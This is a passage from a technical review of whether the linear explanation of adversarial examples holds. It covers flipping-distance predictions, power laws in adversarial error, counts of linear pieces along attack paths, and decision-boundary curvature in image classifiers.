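For the single step, the approximation predicted too many errors. For PGD, the network misclassified at least 38% of the digits even though the approximation still placed them on the correct side of the boundary. Pal and Vidal attribute this to PGD's use of the real network's gradients, which implies that those gradients changed along the way. Their flat-boundary assumption therefore describes this network poorly at the distance they attacked it.

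### Predicting where the decision flips

If the logits are nearly straight, their values and slopes at the clean input should predict how far an attack has to go. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, worked out this prediction for a version of FGSM that moves a Euclidean distance ε along the normalised gradient:

x′ = x + ε∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖.

Let h₁, h₂, … be the logits in descending order, and assume that the network classifies the clean input correctly, so that h₁ belongs to the correct class. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits with respect to the input, and let e be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, ∇ℓ = Je. To first order, the logits at the perturbed input are

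h(x′) ≈ h(x) + εΓ, where Γ = JᵀJe/‖Je‖.

Each entry of Γ is the rate at which one logit changes per unit of distance. The gap between the leading logit and the j-th, Δ₁ⱼ = h₁ − hⱼ, shrinks at the rate Γⱼ − Γ₁ and reaches zero at

εⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ/(Γⱼ − Γ₁).

The predicted flipping distance is the smallest positive εⱼ, which is the size of a logit gap divided by the rate at which the gap closes. The formula linearises the logits, not the loss, so the curvature that softmax adds does not affect it.

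Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the three logit gradients are perpendicular to one another and each have length 2. For the cross-entropy loss, e is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class. Here the first class is correct, so e = (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016).

| | Correct class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
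| Rate of change, Γ | −1.49 | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| Gap to the correct class | | 2 | 4 |
| Rate at which the gap closes | | 2.81 | 1.67 |
| Predicted flipping distance | | 0.71 | 2.39 |

The network should switch to the second class at a distance of 0.71. The third class's logit catches up more slowly because the loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the attack mostly pushes the input towards the second class. Cubuk and colleagues observed the same tendency in trained networks, where the gap to the second-highest logit was the first to reach zero in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

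If the logits bend, the prediction is off by a corresponding amount. In the example, if the gap closed 20% more slowly on average than it did at the start, the flip would come at 0.89 instead of 0.71.

Cubuk and colleagues plotted the logits of a single example against their linear approximations. The two agreed closely for small ε, and the approximation gave a good estimate of where the top two logits crossed. They also compared predicted and actual flipping distances for every image in the MNIST test set. The predictions clustered tightly around the true values when the flipping distance was short and scattered more widely when it was longer.

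This is much stronger evidence than a plot for one digit, because it covers a whole test set and tests a prediction that could have failed. But it applies mainly to fragile images. A first-order approximation to a smooth function always becomes accurate at short enough distances, and the images that flip early have short paths. The approximation did worse on the more robust images, where it had to hold over a longer distance.

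Cubuk and colleagues also tested a cruder version of the prediction, replacing each image's rates Γ₁ and Γ₂ with dataset averages so that only the gap Δ₁₂ differed from image to image. It still correlated strongly with the true distances. Much of the variation in flipping distance in this network therefore comes from the gap at the clean input, which does not measure how straight the path is.

### The power law in adversarial error

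In the same paper, Cubuk and colleagues define adversarial error as a network's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy on perturbed inputs. Across very different networks, they found that this error grows as Aε^B for small ε, with B between about 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD. Doubling the perturbation therefore doubles the error when B is 1 and multiplies it by about 2.5 when B is 1.3.

| Networks | Attack | Exponent B |
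|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers, ε below 0.2 | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ε up to 1 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Linear, fully connected and convolutional models on MNIST | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST | PGD | 1.3 |
| Networks on all three datasets | Single step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

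ε is on the 0–255 pixel scale. Every ImageNet classifier, including the adversarially trained ones, had lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.2, which is a fifth of one brightness step.

An exponent near 1 follows from the distribution of logit gaps, so it is not by itself evidence of linearity. If the gap between the top logit and the runner-up closes at a typical rate c, an attack of size ε changes the predicted class of images whose gap is below cε. If the density of gaps near zero is a positive constant C, the share of such images is about Ccε, which is proportional to ε, so the exponent B is 1. Cubuk and colleagues show that independent random logits have such a density, and they found the same in every trained network they examined. Close to zero, the gap between the top two logits of a large ImageNet classifier had nearly the same distribution as the gap between the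 top two of ten numbers drawn at random.

The derivation assumes that gaps close in proportion to ε, which is true of any differentiable network with a non-zero gradient when ε is small enough. If a gap closes by cε + kε², the second term is negligible at small ε, however much the logits curve at larger ε. The ImageNet exponents come from perturbations at least 20 times smaller than the common budget of 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 exponent from perturbations at least 8 times smaller than 8/255. A network could follow the power law in this range and still be far from linear at the full budget. The least-likely-class attack gives exponents of about 2 on the same kinds of network, which confirms that B depends on the attack as well as on the model.

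Cubuk and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the power law. They argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are inherently uncertain and leave many inputs with small gaps between logits, not because of high dimension or depth. But small gaps alone cannot explain fragility, because the distance to a flipped decision is the gap divided by the rate at which it closes. Doubling every logit doubles both the gaps and the rates, so every decision flips at the same distance as before.

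They tried to enlarge the gaps by penalizing uncertain predictions during training, which reduced the number of small gaps. The networks became more resistant to attacks computed from their own gradients, but not significantly more resistant to attacks computed on another network.

Robust networks have smaller logit gaps. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The standard network classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and none under attack, while the adversarially trained one scored 74.0% and 41.5%. Yet the adversarially trained network's gaps were much smaller on average, with a peak at zero and few above five, so its gaps must shrink far more slowly under attack. Within that network, images with larger gaps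 survived attacks more often. The gap is therefore useful for comparing images, though misleading for comparing networks.

### Gradients along 100 steps in robust models

The flipping-distance test uses only the gradient at the clean input. Melamed and colleagues measured how the gradient changes on the way to the adversarial example, in two adversarially trained models from a public ranking of robust networks. The models were WRN-28-10, a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-100 (100 classes, with images the same size as CIFAR-10's), and Swin-L, a vision transformer for ImageNet. At the usual budgets, they computed the relative gradient change α, along with its counterpart α_part for each of 100 equal steps, and averaged both over the test images.

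In random directions, α and α_part stayed very small for both models and varied little between images. In the gradient direction, α_part was still very small, but α was larger and varied much more between images, because small changes accumulated along the path. Their total depends on whether they point the same way. If the gradient changes by 1% of its original length at each of 100 steps, the total is 100% when all the changes line up and about 10% when they are independent.

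The difference between the two kinds of direction is probably larger than it appears. The random perturbation moved every pixel by the full ε. For the adversarial one, Melamed and colleagues rescaled the gradient so that its largest coordinate equalled ε, which leaves most coordinates well below it. If the gradient's coordinates were normally distributed, the adversarial path would have only about a quarter of the Euclidean length of the random one. So the gradient changed more along the adversarial path even though that path was shorter. These measurements also stop well short of a full FGSM perturbation.

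The average α in adversarial directions was nearly the same for both models, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues count this in favour of near-linearity, reasoning that α should fall, or at least not rise, as the dimension grows. But their formal definition requires α to fall towards zero, which a constant α doesn't do. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, especially when they differ in architecture, training data and budget as well as input size. Even for random ReLU networks, the estimates in the previous section give only a modest fall in α between these two input sizes, from 0.20 to 0.14 at the full budgets.

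Melamed and colleagues also plotted logits along adversarial paths beside the straight lines predicted from the clean image. The curves stayed close to these lines but were not exactly straight. The logits looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, had failed. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, and that such images cause the high variance in α. If so, average measurements best describe the images that are easily fooled, much as in the MNIST comparison.

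Both models were adversarially trained, so neither is typical of ordinary networks. Paiton and colleagues found flatter decision boundaries in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones of the same architecture, so an ordinary classifier's α could well be larger.

### Choosing targets by linear distance

Melamed and colleagues built an attack, MALT, on the linear approximation. Many attacks try to push an image towards a particular wrong class, and with 1,000 classes, trying each one takes too long. AutoAttack's targeted attacks therefore try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. For an affine network, the distance from x to the boundary with class j is

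(h₁ − hⱼ)/‖∇h₁ − ∇hⱼ‖,

so the nearest class need not be the one with the smallest gap. For instance, a class with a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of 1 is at distance 2, while one with a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of 2 is at distance 1.5. This is the same kind of ratio as the one Cubuk and colleagues used, except that each class has its own best direction. MALT computes it for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nearest nine, using a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

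On five ImageNet models, robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack, a difference of one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 models, it was 0 to 0.07 points lower, or at most seven images out of 10,000. Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 model and kept the best result, but took AutoAttack's scores from the public ranking, so chance may account for some of the CIFAR-100 difference.

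MALT was also about five times faster on ImageNet. Most of the saving comes from running one attack instead of four, so the speedup doesn't measure how good the ranking is. The order in which the targets succeeded is more informative. Melamed and colleagues ran the same PGD variant on Swin-L with the linear ranking and with the ranking by logits, and a larger share of the successful attacks came on the first target with the linear ranking. In two of their examples, MALT succeeded with the classes that had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack never targets.

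The gradient at the clean image thus gives useful information about which boundary is closest. But the predicted distances could still be wrong, because the order would not change if bending made every boundary 30% farther away than predicted. MALT also searches for the perturbation with 100 gradient steps per target, so it can succeed even if the path is not straight.

### Transformers

Swin-L is one of the few transformers with published measurements of logits along the path to an adversarial example. There seem to be few others in work from 2025 and 2026, and the closest studies perturb something other than the input or track internal activations instead of logits.

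*Semantic Router* (2025), which presents an attack on language models that accept images, compares the true image features with a first-order prediction. The expansion starts at the adversarial perturbation and moves in the direction of the input image, so the path differs from the one between a clean image and its adversarial version. All the models were close to linear for small steps, but the prediction error became substantial for larger ones.

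*Chaos in reason* (2026) perturbs the representation of a single token, a word or part of one, and follows the disturbance through the layers of a language model. The size of the disturbance was proportional to the starting radius raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a linear response gives exactly 1. The starting points form a small cluster around the token and were not chosen by an adversarial attack. The exponent has the same weakness as the power law above, because any smooth network gives a value near 1 at small enough radii.

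At larger distances, language models look less linear. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the output moved. Small rotations had little effect, forming a plateau before the response rose, whereas a linear response would have grown steadily from the start. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had already measured the width of such plateaus in GPT-2 for perturbations towards random activations. The response can still be proportional to the perturbation within a plateau, so these results don't conflict with the exponent near 1.

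Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also combined pairs of directions. Some came from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from a search for directions with a large downstream effect, which is the nearest equivalent to an attack in their study. They fitted an exponent p to the rotations needed to leave the plateau. If the response is linear and the two directions have perpendicular effects, p is 2. It was about 2 for random directions, about 2.3 for contrasting prompts, and between those values for the searched directions. For two equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a perturbation about 5% larger than the linear prediction. This is a small departure from linearity, and the plateau is a more obvious one.

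The closest parallel to the flipping-distance test changes the weights instead of the input. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) changes the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and compares the resulting logits with a first-order prediction. At the scale of its main experiments, the linearised logits reproduced 89.7% of the cases where the model's top choice of next token changed, and agreement fell with larger weight changes. An equivalent test for adversarial changes to a prompt's embeddings would show whether the approximation works as well for inputs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a first-order expansion to study how rewording a prompt affects the output, but it assumes the approximation holds and acknowledges that this may introduce errors.

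## Counting the linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version

A logit curve that looks smooth on a plot can contain hundreds of small bends. A ReLU network is exactly affine between bends, so an algorithm can find all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur used such an algorithm to count the linear pieces between images and their adversarial versions, and concluded that the results falsify the core assumption of the linear explanation.

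### How ExactLine finds the breakpoints

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative entries to zero. The last step is the same as multiplying negative entries by 0 and the rest by 1. As long as no entry changes sign, these multipliers stay fixed and the layers together compute a single affine map. Inputs with the same multipliers therefore lie on the same linear piece. Each piece has flat edges, where a neuron switches on or off.

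The algorithm, ExactLine, follows a segment from Q to R through the network one layer at a time. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so this step adds no breakpoints. At the ReLU step, entry i changes steadily from Qᵢ to Rᵢ and reaches zero at the fraction

t = −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

of the way along. Every such t between 0 and 1 is a breakpoint. The path that leaves the layer is a chain of straight segments, and ExactLine repeats the calculation on each of them at the next layer. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so a breakpoint 40% of the way along one of these segments is also 40% of the way along the matching stretch of the input path.

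Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and computes a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. Over those ten years, the input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so it reaches zero a third of the way through. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2 and reaches zero two thirds of the way through. The path therefore has three linear pieces, with breakpoints at ages 23.3 and 26.7.

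A second layer then computes ReLU(score − premium). The difference goes from −4 to −2 on the first piece, from −2 to 1 on the second and from 1 to 2 on the third. It crosses zero only on the second piece, which adds a breakpoint at age 25.6. The final output is zero on both sides of age 23.3, so it no longer bends there, but the algorithm still lists that breakpoint unless a further step removes redundant points. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that real networks rarely produce such points. Even so, the list doesn't show how sharp each bend is.

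With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces on a segment can grow like d to the power l in the worst case. In practice most neurons don't switch along a given segment, and ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It takes over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window. The adversarial tests use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

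### Pieces along the FGSM direction

For each image, Sotoudeh and Thakur took the line segment to an FGSM example that the network misclassified and a second segment to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance. They divided the number of linear pieces on each segment by its length to get a density. In their illustration, a picture of a bird that the network labeled "cat" after the FGSM perturbation, the density was 213 pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction and 129 in the random one.

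The FGSM direction usually had more pieces than the random direction. The table gives the median ratio of the FGSM density to the random density, with the interquartile range in brackets. DiffAI is a training method designed to make a network's robustness provable.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
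| Adversarial, with PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

The excess is consistent on CIFAR-10 and weaker on MNIST, where about a quarter of the ordinary network's FGSM segments had no more pieces than the random ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the excess to mean that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions. But an attack direction also changes the logits far more than a random direction does, so it probably changes the inputs of the later neurons more too, and more of them cross zero. The FGSM direction could easily have fewer bends than the random one per unit of change in the logits.

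Robust training reduced the number of pieces in most comparisons. Along FGSM segments on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network and 1.5 times as many as the PGD-trained one. Sotoudeh and Thakur report up to five times fewer pieces, which matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the ordinary network had 3.1 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network, but only 0.88 times as many as the PGD-trained one. Adversarial training with PGD thus increased the count on MNIST, an exception to their conclusion that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear.

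### Many pieces and a nearly constant gradient

These counts show that the networks are not exactly affine between an image and its FGSM example. However, the linear explanation requires only a nearly constant gradient, which a network can have even with many linear pieces, as in the random ReLU network described earlier.

Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggests that most bends in trained networks are too small or too random to have much effect on the average gradient along a path. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining predictions, uses this average along the path from a black image to the real one. Calculating it exactly takes one gradient for every linear piece, and the average path had between 2,583 and 14,065 pieces on three CIFAR-10 networks. But 137 to 269 evenly spaced gradients, about one for every 20 to 50 pieces, were enough to come within 5% of the exact answer.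 The path from a black image is much longer than an adversarial one, and these figures leave out images that needed more than 1,000 gradients.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested whether the gradient is nearly constant. They compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on every piece along the FGSM segment and averaged the error, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error over all images was above 250%, which they took as further evidence against the explanation.

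This is a more serious challenge than the piece counts. If the error is relative to the length of the starting gradient, like the measure α, the gradient must also have grown. A gradient that keeps its length can change by at most 200%, which happens when it reverses direction. An average of 250% therefore requires the gradients along the way to be, on average, at least 1.5 times as long as the starting one. A few images with very small starting gradients could account for much of this high average.

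The error also depends on which function's gradient is taken. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. If the other gradients were also gradients of the loss, softmax alone could produce a large error. In the earlier two-class example, where the margin is exactly linear, the same average computed for the loss is about 2,700%.

### The gradient along the path

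Even for logits, a large change in the gradient does not imply a bent response. The change in a logit z between x and x + v is

z(x + v) − z(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇z(x + tv)·v dt.

Of the gradient's 3,072 components on CIFAR-10, only the one along v enters this integral. ExactLine's definition of a linear piece accordingly requires only that the derivative along the segment be constant.

A small ReLU network with two inputs shows how far the two can diverge:

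f(x, y) = x + 4·ReLU(y + 0.025(x − 0.2)) − 8·ReLU(y + 0.025(x − 0.6)).

At the origin both ReLUs are off and the gradient is (1, 0), so an attack that raises f by following the sign of the gradient moves along the x-axis. With a budget of 1 per coordinate, it ends at (1, 0). The first ReLU switches on at x = 0.2 and the second at x = 0.6.

| Stretch of the path | Gradient | Slope along the path | Relative change in the full gradient | f at the end of the stretch | Linear prediction |
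|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x from 0.2 to 0.6 | (1.1, 4) | 1.1 | 400% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| x from 0.6 to 1 | (0.9, −4) | 0.9 | 400% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average change in the full gradient, weighted by length, is 320%. By Sotoudeh and Thakur's measure, this network is less linear than theirs, but the linear prediction is never wrong by more than 0.04 and is exact at the end. The single step is also nearly optimal, because the two ReLU terms together never add more than 0.04 to f, so no perturbation within the budget can raise f above 1.04.

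In high dimensions, a gradient can change a lot while the slope along the attack path changes very little. Suppose that the gradient of a logit gap on CIFAR-10 has normally distributed components and then changes by 250% of its length. The slope along the FGSM path changes by only about 6% if the change points in a random direction, but by more than 300% if the change lies entirely along the path. The 250% figure alone doesn't show which case holds. Assuming a random direction probably understates the change in slope, since the neurons that switch on an attack path are likely to be ones that respond to the attack.

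To settle the question, one would measure the slope of the gap between the correct logit and its main rival on each piece and compare it with the slope at the clean image. ExactLine finds the breakpoints, and the slope on a piece is the change in the gap from one end to the other divided by the piece's length, so this needs no gradients beyond the one FGSM already uses. However many pieces an attack on an ordinary network crossed, the linear explanation's premise would hold for it if the slopes stayed within, say, 20% of the starting slope until the decision flipped, and would fail if they changed severalfold. Repeating the measurement in random directions would show whether attack paths are unusually curved.

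The flipping-distance predictions of Cubuk and colleagues are a coarser version of this test, since they depend only on the average slope up to the flip. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) also measures along the path, tracking the curvature of the loss in the FGSM direction during adversarial training, and finds that the curvature stays small when training uses PGD. This result is about the loss of adversarially trained networks and doesn't show how the logits of ordinarily trained networks behave.

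### The size of the piece around an image

Other researchers have measured how far an input can move in any direction without leaving its linear piece. For a hidden neuron with value zⱼ before its ReLU, the distance from the input to the border where the neuron switches on or off is |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖. The smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons is the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside the piece.

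Lee and colleagues computed this radius for every MNIST test image in a fully connected network with four layers. The median was 0.0006 and the largest value 0.0091, in Euclidean distance, and no two of the 10,000 images lay on the same piece. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) reports that attacks of length 0.3, about 500 times the median radius, raised the error of another small MNIST network from 1.7% to only 9.7%. The nearest border usually isn't in the direction of an attack, so the piece may extend much farther along the attack path than its radius suggests, but it would have to extend hundreds of times farther to reach most adversarial examples.

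Croce and colleagues check directly whether the nearest adversarial example is on the same piece as the image. They compute d_B, the distance from the image to the nearest edge of its piece, and d_D, the distance at which the affine function on that piece would change the predicted class. If d_D is no larger than d_B, the nearest adversarial example lies within the piece, at exactly the distance d_D. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a piece can extend farther towards the decision boundary than towards its nearest edge.

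With ordinary training, the condition held for 0.02% to 1.12% of test images in six fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and German traffic signs, and for none in three convolutional networks. These results are stronger evidence against exact affinity than the piece counts for FGSM, because they concern the closest adversarial examples, which are the most likely to share a linear piece with the original image.

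### Enlarging the pieces

Both groups then trained networks to have larger pieces. Lee and colleagues wanted stable gradients so that explanations based on them would be reliable. Their penalty, ROLL, pushes each neuron's value away from zero and shrinks its gradient. The median radius on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. In the network with the largest pieces, some pieces contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

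The gains were much smaller on a realistic network, an 18-layer ResNet that classified photographs of 256 kinds of object. Finding exact radii for this network required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues sampled gradients near each image. ROLL reduced the median change in the true class's gradient by about 6%.

Croce and colleagues, by contrast, aimed for robustness. Their penalty, MMR, pushes both the edges of the linear piece and the decision boundary away from each training image, using a separate term for each. They measured the share of test images whose nearest adversarial example provably lies on the same piece. MMR raised this share to 99.97% and 94.86% in the two fully connected traffic-sign networks, and to about 10% in the fully connected Fashion-MNIST networks. The share stayed at or below 0.2% on MNIST and never exceeded 0.09% in the convolutional networks.

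For the traffic-sign networks, even the strictest form of local linearity holds for nearly every image, yet adversarial examples still exist. In the network with one hidden layer, their average distance from the original images was 0.69. Because Croce and colleagues could compute the nearest adversarial example exactly, they could also check the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard iterative method, on this network. For 18.5% of the images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary. The attack missed the nearest adversarial example even though the network was exactly affine all the way to it, so such a failure is poor evidence of curvature.

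On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, attacks raised the error of an ordinary convolutional network to 91.0% and that of one trained with MMR to 57.5%. MMR also raised the error on clean images from 24.6% to 34.6%. Adversarial training did better on both measures, with 52.5% error under attack and 27.0% on clean images. However, Croce and colleagues could prove that no attack within the budget would raise the MMR network's error above 61.0%, whereas the limit they could prove for the adversarially trained network was 88.5%.

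To find out what the larger pieces contributed, they also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term. The table compares these networks with ones trained on the full penalty. The certified distance is an average lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the decision, and the attack distance is the average length of the perturbations the Carlini-Wagner attack found.

| Network | Certified distance, boundary term only | Certified distance, full MMR | Attack distance, boundary term only | Attack distance, full MMR |
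|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.13 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.18 |

The full penalty increased the certified distance in every network, by up to five times. It had no consistent effect on the attack distance, which rose in three networks, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Enlarging the pieces made robustness much easier to prove because larger pieces leave fewer neurons that might switch within the budget, and verification methods handle such neurons poorly.

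Robust training can also produce larger pieces as a by-product. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. These included adversarial training with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.75, and a penalty on the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs) at each training image. This singular value is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small input change. The two methods gave about the same robustness. Both greatly increased the share of neurons that kept their state when the input moved away from a test image, but had no such effect around random points far from the data.

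Roth and colleagues also measured linearity across many pieces. They compared the activations in the last hidden layer with a linear prediction from the clean image, at increasing distances in random and adversarial directions. In the two robust networks, the prediction stayed accurate up to about the training distance of 1.75, even in adversarial directions and well beyond the edge of the first piece. The prediction was much less accurate in the ordinary network, where the largest singular value also grew with distance from the image. That growth fits the longer gradients implied by Sotoudeh and Thakur's 250%.

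However, Roth and colleagues reported the prediction error in absolute terms, so, like γ, it depends on the scale of the output. This weakens the comparison between networks, because robust training makes the activations respond less to any perturbation. The robust networks may therefore appear linear partly because they are flat. Dividing the error by the size of the predicted change would separate linearity from flatness.

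## Curvature of the loss and of the decision boundary

The input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows in which directions the gradient changes, which the 250% gradient error that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured does not. For a unit vector z, Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along z, and zᵀHz is the rate at which the slope along z changes. The eigenvalues of H give this second rate for 3,072 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10, so one can check whether the loss bends more in adversarial directions than in others.

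For an ImageNet input, the full matrix H would have about 23 billion entries, so researchers compute products Hz instead. Each product takes little more computation than a gradient. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on poisoned training data, uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the largest eigenvalues from these products alone.

### Curvature at a chosen scale

The Hessian H of a ReLU network's logits is zero at almost every input, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate curvature by comparing gradients at two inputs a distance h apart. The estimate can rise or fall as h grows.

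The first case in the table is the earlier two-class example, in which the margin falls linearly from 4 to −4 along a path of length 1 and the softmax is the only source of curvature in the loss. The second is a very wide random ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, in which the relative gradient change α grows as the square root of the distance.

| Step h | Loss with a linear margin: estimated second derivative | Random ReLU network: α divided by h |
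|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0.11 |

A short step misses the loss's strong curvature near the decision boundary. In the random network, short steps exaggerate the curvature because the small jumps in the gradient partly cancel over longer distances. If the network has only 10,000 neurons, a step of 0.0001 crosses no border between pieces in more than 99% of directions, and the estimate in those directions is exactly zero. No step length h is correct in general, but learning about an attack requires a step about as long as the attack.

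It is hard to tell whether published measurements meet that condition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no h for their eigenvalue profiles. For CURE, a training penalty based on the same estimate, they use h = 1.5 and pixel values from 0 to 255. If h is in those units, the step changes each pixel by about 0.03 of a brightness level, roughly 1/300 of the common budget of 8/255. If h instead refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, the step is nearly as long as a full-budget perturbation.

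Smooth activation functions make it possible to compute curvature without finite differences, but the width of their bend sets the scale at which curvature is measured. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, which rounds off the kink over a width of roughly 1/β, so a larger β makes each bend sharper and narrower.

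### Boundaries that are flat in most directions

Let F be the logit of an image's class minus the logit of a neighbouring class, so that the decision boundary is the surface F = 0. At a point on that surface, the curvature along a unit vector v that lies in the surface is

κ(v) = vᵀH_F v / ‖∇F‖,

where H_F is the Hessian of F. Its size is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. The principal curvatures are the values of κ along 3,071 perpendicular directions, starting with the most strongly curved. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves them unchanged, and the softmax has no effect on them.

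In a ReLU network the decision boundary consists of flat facets, so *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines its curvature by the angle between neighbouring facets. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that the curvature of such a boundary is everywhere "either zero or undefined", and that finite differences in effect measure a smoothed version of it.

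In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network-in-Network. For each of 1,000 images, they found the closest boundary point and computed the curvatures there. The large majority were close to zero, but a few directions had substantial curvature, more often negative than positive.

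In the convention of their detection algorithm, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image. One of their tables has the signs reversed, which would be consistent with subtracting the logits in the other order. Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative average curvature near natural images in ordinarily trained networks. Measuring at the boundary point closest to the image may explain part of this. If the boundary curved towards the image there with a radius smaller than its distance from the image, another boundary point would be closer. Positive curvature at the closest point therefore cannot exceed one divided by the distance, while negative curvature has no such limit.

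An average can also hide strong curvature, because a direction with curvature 10 cancels one with −10. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives this reason for avoiding the sum of the eigenvalues when measuring curvature with respect to a network's weights.

Paiton and colleagues dispute the formulas that earlier researchers used for boundary curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r. The formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had an average error of 0.5 for a circle of radius 1 and 0.1 for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. The formula returns n values for a surface in n dimensions, which has only n − 1 principal curvatures. The extra value belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface, and a zero there would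 produce exactly these errors. Fawzi and colleagues keep only the nonzero values, so this flaw doesn't affect their curvature profile.

A formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had much larger errors because, as printed, it does not first scale the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues omit the same step from their printed formula, but they describe the matrix this affects as a projection onto the boundary's tangent directions, which is true only if the gradient is scaled. If their code did scale the gradient, their finding stands.

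The mostly flat boundary is only weak evidence for the linear explanation. The shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, while boundary curvature measures bending only along the boundary. The logits could therefore curve sharply along that perturbation without affecting any principal curvature. For example, F = 1 − (w·x)² is a parabola along w, but its boundaries are perfectly flat.

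### Curved directions and class information

Fawzi and colleagues also found that different images share the directions along which the boundary curves most. They collected these directions at 100 training images and extracted the shared ones. At 1,000 unseen images, the boundary curved far more along these shared directions than along random ones. They then measured how much of various perturbations lay in the subspace spanned by the 200 leading shared directions.

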